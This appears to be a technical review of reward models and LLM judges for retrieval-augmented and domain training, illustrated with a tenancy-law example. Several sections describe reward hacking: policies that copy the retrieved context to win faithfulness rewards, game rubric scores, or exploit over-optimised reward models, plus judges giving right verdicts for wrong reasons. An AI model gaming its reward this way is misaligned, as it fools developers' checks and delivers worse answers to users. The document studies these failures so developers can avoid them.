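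A filter could give less weight to agreement between judges that tend to err together. Hossain and colleagues built one, but it needs some trusted labels to estimate which errors the judges share. They also trained a selector to choose between this filter, majority voting and two other rules. It used 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight fact-checking datasets and chose majority voting every time. Kohli found that established ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

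### Criteria that a model writes

Another remedy is to give the judge a list of criteria for each question, which works well if a person writes the list. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 general preference pairs and had experts write two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. They then measured the percentage of pairs on which judges matched the human preference.

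| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The low scores in the first column are partly by design, since many pairs have a rejected answer that is longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap between the last two columns is harder to dismiss, because only the criteria changed. Five methods of generating criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of each method's criteria matched no human criterion. Generating more lists of criteria didn't help.

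A reward model trained on labels with these errors would learn to score guesses above abstentions when evidence is missing. For example, one prompt asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria require the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written criteria check the arithmetic, so they pass an answer that assumes 3% and fail one that asks for the rate.

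Even with human-written criteria, judges sometimes noted that an answer failed an essential requirement and then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Still, a lawyer who writes "the answer must give every notice period in the current section 12" improves the labels for every pair on that question.

### Critiques

A judge can also explain each verdict, which lets developers check its reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that many correct verdicts had wrong reasons. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B both write an explanation before naming the better answer. They matched human preferences on one test set 74.1% and 74.7% of the time, but among those correct verdicts, 40% of Qwen's explanations and 59% of RRM's missed the real reason, for example by praising bullet points when the answers differed in empathy.

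Lai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, rewarding a verdict only if both the choice and the explanation were right. The share of correct verdicts with bad reasons fell to 29%, compared with 47% after training on the choices alone. Accuracy barely differed (76.3% against 75.5%).

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, using human reviews where the dataset had them, and also judged whether each new explanation matched the reference. If Gemini treated the repealed rule as current, it would accept "section 12 requires 60 days" as a good reason. A tenancy lawyer can spot that error in seconds when reading the explanation, but a bare label contains no reasoning to check.

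### Reward models that search for their own failures

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model to find its own mistakes. Their method, REFORM, has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the preference data so that it writes answers of the preferred kind, and another on the reversed data so that it writes answers of the rejected kind.
2. Have the first policy write a new answer. At each token, choose from its most likely continuations one that the reward model scores low. Do the opposite with the second policy.
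3. Keep a new "good" answer only if it scores below the original rejected one, and a new "bad" answer only if it scores above the original chosen one.
4. Add these answers to the data with the labels they should have, and retrain.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested this on two datasets about helpfulness and safety, starting from the 5% of pairs that the reward model had learned best. The retrained models were on average harder to mislead with padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, but slightly easier to mislead with capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Both drops are within the margin of error for 512 pairs.

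REFORM assumes that the original labels are correct. If they favour the repealed rule, the first policy learns to write "60 days" as a good answer. When the reward model scores one of these answers low, REFORM treats the low score as a failure and retrains the model to score such answers higher. It can therefore make a reward model more consistent with its labels, but it can't detect wrong labels. Pathmanathan and Huang note that people could label the new answers before retraining, which would remove this limit for the answers they checked.

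### Where to spend expert labels

Finding a shared error requires information from outside the models, such as an expert's label or the text of the current statute. Even a few trusted labels can reduce a known bias. Li and colleagues used a held-out set to adjust GPT-4's scores on human-labelled pairs that included answers from models trained on GPT-4's output. The adjustment cut its bias towards those answers from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Telling GPT-4 in the prompt to avoid the bias didn't help.

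A random sample is an inefficient way to find a narrow error. If one question in 100 depends on the repealed rule, 200 randomly chosen pairs will contain about two such questions, and two odd labels look like noise. A lawyer could check 20 pairs about recently amended sections in a little over three hours, and if the judge had got 19 of them wrong, the problem would be obvious. The developer could then add the current rule to the judge's prompt as a reference and relabel every pair on the subject, which would help more than correcting only those 20 labels.

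Developers can choose which cases to send to the lawyer without knowing the errors in advance. For example, they can ask the judge each question with and without the context and send the cases where its answers differ, since those are where its memory conflicts with the documents. This check would catch the repealed rule only if the judge followed the new section 12 when answering, and it would miss any error that also appears in the documents. Experts therefore still need to label some randomly chosen pairs to find errors that nobody anticipated.

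## Using the reward model to improve answers

A reward model can order most pairs correctly and still make a system worse when developers use it to select answers or train the system. Pairwise accuracy is an average over a test set, so errors on kinds of answers that are rare in that set barely lower it. Selection and training favor the answers with the highest scores, and the reward model overrates some of those answers.

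### Best-of-N on the tenancy question

Suppose the context is the original section 12, and the policy writes only three kinds of answer about the notice period.

| Kind of answer | Share of the policy's answers | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Good: "60 days, or 90 after two years" | 50% | 2 |
| Incomplete: "60 days" | 45% | 1 |
| Harmful: both periods, plus an invented right to ignore any notice that gives no reason | 5% | 3 |

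The reward model ranks the harmful answer first, perhaps because it learned from a judge that favored thorough answers, whereas a tenancy lawyer would rank that answer last. If a developer draws random pairs of answers of different kinds from this policy, 83% of the pairs contain a good answer and an incomplete one. The reward model orders those pairs correctly and the others incorrectly, so its pairwise accuracy is 83%, close to the 84.3% that Zhang and colleagues report for their reward model.

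In best-of-N selection, the user sees a harmful answer if any of the N answers is harmful, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N. The user sees a good answer with probability 0.95^N − 0.45^N.

| N | Average score of the selected answer | Good | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 2.14 | 77% | 19% |
| 16 | 2.56 | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 2.96 | 4% | 96% |

As N increases, the score keeps rising, but the share of good answers rises and then falls sharply. This is over-optimisation, and a developer who looked only at the score would choose an N of 64.

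The effect of the reward model's errors depends heavily on where in its ranking they fall. If the reward model scored the harmful answer at 1.5, it would still wrongly rank that answer above the incomplete one, but best-of-16 would show the user a good answer more than 99.9% of the time. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from theory. They trace over-optimisation to errors among the highest-scoring answers, where the reward model can't reliably tell excellent answers from great ones. An untrained model writes few answers of that quality, so the reward model has few examples from which to learn the difference.

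The Kullback–Leibler penalty in reinforcement learning weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Harmful answers would make up 17% of the ideal policy's output with the penalty's weight β at 1, and 94% with β at 0.2. Developers can't tell from the scores which β is safe, so they need some outside judgement of the answers.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a judge overrated answers in a real training run, though in mathematics. On problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. Training on those problems still helped, but less than training with the answer key. The paper also notes that reward-model benchmark scores are poor predictors of reinforcement learning results.

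### What RAFT achieved for RAG-Reward

Zhang and colleagues used their reward model and 3,000 prompts to train two small policies with one round of RAFT, which fine-tunes a policy on the best of its own answers. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each evaluator preferred the trained policy's answer to the untrained policy's.

| Policy and evaluator | WebGLM (questions) | Yelp (descriptions) | XSum (summaries) | Average |
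|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, the reward model | 64.2 | 77.8 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B, o3-mini | 61.2 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 68.4 |
| Mistral-7B, people | 62.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, the reward model | 62.6 | 75.0 | 64.0 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, o3-mini | 60.0 | 73.6 | 63.2 | 65.6 |

The reward model picked the answers that the policies trained on, and o3-mini labelled the pairs that the reward model trained on, so the trained policies were likely to win when either one judged them. The human judgments are better evidence, and they cover 150 prompts. That gives a margin of error of about 8 points, so the preference for the trained policy is probably real. On the question-answering prompts alone, people preferred it on 31 of 50, with a confidence interval of roughly 48% to 75%, so it may not have improved on that task.

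The human average was only slightly below o3-mini's, so there is no sign of over-optimisation. However, one round with 16 answers per prompt applies only mild optimisation pressure, and Zhang and colleagues say that computing limits kept them from larger runs and more complex algorithms. They also compare the trained policies only with the untrained ones. Choosing the best of 16 answers with an off-the-shelf reward model might have worked nearly as well, and testing this would show what the 35,000 RAG pairs added.

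### Training the retriever instead

A reward model can also score documents. Nguyen, Chin and Tai (2024), in *Reward-RAG*, left the answering model unchanged and tuned the search that supplies its context:

1. GPT-4o labelled documents as not relevant, moderately relevant or highly relevant to a question. It did this for 9,000 questions, with three to five documents each.
2. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict the labels.
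3. The reward model scored the top 50 documents for each of about 100,000 questions. Documents above a threshold became positive examples and the others negative ones.
4. The retriever's embedding model trained on these examples.

The reward model's loss is the squared error

loss = average of (r(q, d) − w)²

where r(q, d) is its score for document d and question q, and w is the value of GPT-4o's label. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this ties the scores to a fixed scale, so a single threshold for all questions makes sense. The retriever then trains on a different loss, called InfoNCE:

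loss = −log[ e^sim(q, d⁺) / (e^sim(q, d⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, d⁻)) ]

Here sim is the similarity between two embeddings, d⁺ is a positive document, and the sum runs over the negative documents. The loss falls as the question's embedding becomes more similar to the positive document's embedding relative to those of the negative documents.

GPT-4o's labels were fairly noisy. Nguyen and colleagues compared them with the known answers on a sample of 50 questions and found that 83% were correct when the prompt broke the task into steps, and 70% when it gave examples instead.

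The retriever improved a lot on general questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, its score for placing relevant documents high in the first ten results rose from 41.7 to 60.0, measured against the benchmark's own labels. With these documents, GPT-4 matched the reference answer on 50.9% of the questions, compared with 50.6% for RankRAG, the best earlier system in the comparison. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4 did slightly better without documents (84.8%) than with them (84.4%).

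The medical results are much weaker. All figures are percentages correct by the tests' answer keys.

| Medical test | GPT-4 without retrieval | GPT-4 with ordinary retrieval | GPT-4 with Reward-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 39.6 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| BioASQ | 84.3 | 92.6 | 90.3 |
| MMLU-med | 89.4 | 87.2 | 84.4 |
| MedQA | 83.9 | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| MedMCQA | 69.8 | 66.6 | 57.4 |

Nguyen and colleagues report first place on PubMedQA, but by only 0.2 points, and ordinary retrieval did better on the other four tests. Most of the comparison figures come from other papers, so differences in prompts may explain part of the gap. The results still do not support the idea that a relevance reward improves answers in medicine.

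Better retrieval doesn't always give better answers. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Reading Between the Chapters*, redesigned a RAG system for questions about novels several times, by hand and without training any model. Between the second and third versions, the share of required chapters it retrieved rose from 52% to 69%, but the share of answers that a judge model flagged as wrong also rose, from 22% to 40%. A new checking step often rejected correct passages because the book didn't use the same words as the question. A developer who tunes a retriever with a reward model therefore still has to test the answers.

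### Rewards for using the evidence

If the goal is an answer that depends on the context, a developer can measure that dependence directly. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, calculate how much less likely the policy's own answer becomes when a supporting document is missing:

E(y) = log P(y | q, D) − log P(y | q, D without d*)

Here y is the answer, q is the question, D is the set of retrieved documents, and d* is the supporting document whose removal lowers the probability most. The reward is zero if E(y) is below a threshold and E(y) / √T otherwise, where T is the number of tokens. This method doesn't use a learned reward model, but the training questions need labels that mark the supporting documents.

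Suppose a good answer about the notice period has 16 tokens, and its log-probability is −4 with section 12 in the context and −20 without it. Then E is 16, and the reward is 16 / 4 = 4. An answer from memory would be about equally likely with or without the section, so its reward would be close to zero.

The √T was chosen by experiment. With no correction for length, the policy soon wrote repetitive answers that ran to the maximum length, because every extra token drawn from the documents added to E. Dividing by T stopped the answers from growing but hindered learning. With √T, length rose at first and then levelled off.

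This reward is based on faithfulness, so it can favour what Tan and colleagues call "faithfully wrong" answers, which repeat an error in a document. They therefore also tried multiplying this reward by an accuracy reward, which is 1 if the reference answer appears in the text and 0 otherwise. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3-8B, as the percentage of answers that were correct according to the reference answers. The average covers seven test sets, including PubMed questions.

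| Training | Average, with reasoning | PubMed, with reasoning | PubMed, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 81.6 | 77.2 | 43.0 |
| Accuracy reward | 83.6 | 78.0 | 58.2 |
| Accuracy and citation rewards | 83.9 | 80.0 | 74.8 |
| Likelihood reward | 83.8 | 78.6 | 75.6 |
| Likelihood × accuracy | 85.0 | 79.8 | 74.8 |

The training questions were general, so the medical gains came without medical data, much like the gains from Wikipedia data in *Genie*. On PubMed, though, the likelihood reward did no better overall than a simple reward for correct answers and citing the right documents. Its advantage was clearer with a 30-billion-parameter model, which scored 78.0% without reasoning after the combined training and 71.6% after training for accuracy and citations.

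Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs extra passes through the model to compute the likelihoods for each answer, and that it can penalise a policy that correctly contradicts an outdated document. They also left out the Kullback–Leibler penalty because it works against a reward for making the policy's answers more probable. Leaving it out removes one of the usual restraints on over-optimisation.

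A policy can also reach a correct final answer through a bad search. Suppose a tenant of five years asks about notice, and the policy relies on a section about commercial leases that happens to give 90 days too. The answer is right, so a reward based only on the final answer is the same as if the policy had found section 12. *PRO-Step* (Kim, 2026) trains a reward model to assess whether each step of retrieval and reasoning is logically valid and whether the evidence supports it. A tree search guided by this reward model produces pairs of sound and flawed steps, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs. PRO-Step had the best average results on five question-answering benchmarks, measured by overlap with reference answers.

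*MedAgent-R1* (2026) addresses the same problem in medicine by giving a correct answer its accuracy reward only if an entailment model classifies the policy's claims about the evidence as supported by the retrieved text. The answer based on commercial leases might still pass this test, because the 90-day period does appear in the retrieved section. Kim's check on the logic of each step is more likely to catch it.

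### Learning to copy

A model can most easily write a supported sentence by copying one from the context. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) trained answering models on lexical proxies for the criteria that reference-free judges apply. These proxies are formulas based on matching words, such as the overlap between answer and context, and they take little compute. A reference-free judge receives the question, the context and the answer, but no reference answer.

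The policies learned to copy the context. On PubMedQA, whose questions come with research abstracts, policies trained with the pipeline's own training program averaged 0.21 accuracy by the dataset's labels, against 0.51 for the base model. Only answers stated by the policy itself count, so an abstract pasted in place of an answer scores zero. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). A reference-free judge would still rate the copies as highly faithful, because the context supports every word. When a policy answered first and copied afterwards, the answer remained intact and the copied text only added clutter.

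Two other results would worry me if I ran such a system. RAGAS, a widely used set of automatic RAG metrics, returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% for the base model. An average over the scored answers therefore leaves out many of the copies. In a controlled test, a penalty on badly formatted output, a common defence against gaming the reward, made copying worse, with a copy rate of 0.99 compared with 0.27 when only a cleaning step was used.

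Nagori's rewards were fixed formulas, so these figures don't predict how much a policy would copy when trained with a learned reward model like that of Coman and colleagues. A learned model may have been trained on pairs in which a copied passage loses. But the policy still has an incentive to copy wherever the preference labels depend on support from the retrieved passage, as in the pair about Oprah Winfrey's schools, where the copied answer won. Before training a policy, developers can test whether the reward model favors copying by submitting the retrieved passage as the answer to each test question and counting how often it outscores the chosen answer.

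*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found the same behaviour with a reward closer to those in use, which measured the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model found supported. Training on this reward raised the share of copied text in Qwen3.5-9B's answers from 38.8% to 72.8% and cut their average length from 74 words to 14. The usual defences caused other problems. A Kullback–Leibler penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. A penalty on copying made the model decline most questions.

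The paper's proposed remedy rewards the policy for supported sentences that it writes in its own words. In the median setting, this cut the error rate by 38% according to an independent judge model, while the policy wrote 46% more such sentences. Human annotators confirmed the drop in errors.

Rewarding coverage also discourages short or empty answers. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trained a customer-support agent with a reward for both supported claims and coverage of what a human operator had told the customer. Because operators make mistakes, coverage counts only the operator's claims that the company's records support. The trained agent made fewer unsupported claims and answered more often. Filtering the training examples had also reduced unsupported claims, but the agent answered less often.

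### Explicit rubrics

A single learned score doesn't show why an answer scored well, so a developer who sees scores rising can't easily tell whether the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward model. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with weights, that a judge model applies to each answer one criterion at a time. With a rubric, if the harmful answer in the tenancy example scored well, the developer could check which criterion it satisfied and rewrite that criterion.

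*Chasing the Tail* argues that the policy rarely writes excellent answers at first, so developers have to get them from stronger models. A reward model trained on those answers may learn to recognise the stronger model's style, but developers can write a rubric that covers what made the answers better and leaves out the style. The paper builds its rubrics by comparing very good answers that differ from each other. For the tenancy question, such a comparison might add a criterion that the answer must explain when the 60 days begin. Training with these rubrics substantially reduced over-optimisation.

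Experts can supply the criteria cheaply. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, work at the investment company Vanguard and used about 100 examples graded by experts. The examples were rewritten search queries, not answers. A tenant might ask "They want me out, how long have I got?", and a model would rewrite this as "landlord notice period to end tenancy" before the search. Experts graded each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 by whether the documents it retrieved answered the question, and they explained why. From the explanations came a rubric with four weighted criteria:

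rubric score = 0.35 × intent + 0.25 × entities + 0.25 × specificity + 0.15 × form

A judge model scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the formula halves each score. A rewrite that gets 1 for specificity and 2 for every other criterion has an overall score of 0.875. The training reward is a weighted average of this overall score and an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

The method is meant to help with a weakness of GRPO, the training algorithm in this study and several of those above. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares them with one another:

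advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every output in a group gets the same reward, the group provides no training signal. When the reward is pass-or-fail and each of G outputs passes with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a hard prompt with a 10% pass rate and eight outputs, the probability is 43%.

A learned reward model almost never gives eight answers identical scores, but GRPO can turn a meaningless difference between scores into a strong training signal. If seven answers score 2.00 and the eighth scores 2.01, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as it would get with a score of 3.

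Bansal and colleagues also found that varied rewards aren't enough. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite queries from Natural Questions. The last column shows how often the first three results contained the answer document, judged by the dataset's reference answers.

| Reward | Prompts with varied rewards | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question, no rewriting) | – | 71.9% |
| Hit or miss | 6.5% | 68.0% |
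| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded retrieval score and expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

Although the graded retrieval score gave GRPO ample training signal, the resulting rewriter did no better than leaving the question unchanged. The expert rubric added two points. The gain of up to 6% that Bansal and colleagues report is relative to rewriters trained on pass-or-fail or similarly coarse rewards, which did worse than no rewriting.

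Two judge models that were not used in training rated the final answers slightly higher with the rubric (0.755) than without it (0.743), on a scale from 0 to 1. No expert rated the answers. The questions were general and had answers in Wikipedia, so the study doesn't test whether 100 expert gradings are enough for finance.

Scoring with a rubric requires running the judge on every output during training, which means about 630,000 calls for 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each. A small scoring model would need much less compute. Bansal and colleagues warn that a few experts' biases and blind spots spread to everything the policy writes, and they advise rechecking the rubric whenever the documents, the field or the experts change. A language model can write the criteria instead of experts, but in *RubricBench* such criteria missed much of what the human-written ones contained.

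Policies can also learn to game a rubric. In September 2026, Scale Labs, which had published *Chasing the Tail* a year earlier, reported that the scores a judge gives using a rubric during training can keep rising while true quality falls. It proposed a one-line fix modelled on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), using rubric rewards to train a model to write stories raised an automatic measure of repetition from 11.5 to 13.6, and some stories contained stray symbols mid-sentence. A modified method that used pairwise comparisons and a planned training order lowered repetition to 7.5.

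A tenancy rubric that requires both notice periods and a reference to section 12 would give full marks to an answer that simply copies section 12. The rubric would need another criterion, such as answering the tenant's question in the first sentence, but the developer might not think of this until they see the copied answers.

### Whether experts prefer the trained answers

None of these studies shows that experts in a field prefer the answers of a system trained this way. People preferred Zhang and colleagues' trained policy, but they judged it on web questions, restaurant descriptions and news summaries, and the paper doesn't describe their expertise. Nguyen, Tan, Kim and their colleagues relied on reference answers, and Bansal and colleagues on judge models. Sumit and colleagues collected 764 ratings from ten annotators, with an average of 6.5 out of 10, but only for their final version,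 so the ratings can't show an improvement.

A direct comparison of the trained and untrained policies is feasible. For tenancy law, it could use 200 real questions not used in training, including some that the documents can't answer and some about recently amended sections. Both policies would answer from the same context. Two tenancy lawyers would each judge every pair of answers, shown in random order, with access to the current law and without knowing which policy wrote which. They would choose the answer they'd rather give a client, and separately mark any error that could harm the client. If lawyers truly prefer one policy's answers 60% of the time, a test with 200 questions would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. At ten minutes a pair, the test would take the two lawyers 67 hours in total.

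An evaluation should compare the trained policy with the untrained policy and with two controls. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* points out that Qwen models can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are random, so one control should receive the same training with random rewards. The other should train with a general reward model, to show what the domain-specific preference pairs add.

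The lawyers should also judge answers from several points in training, which takes 67 hours per point. If their preference for the trained policy grows along with the reward score, the developer can continue training. If it peaks and then falls while the score still rises, the developer should go back to the version from the peak.
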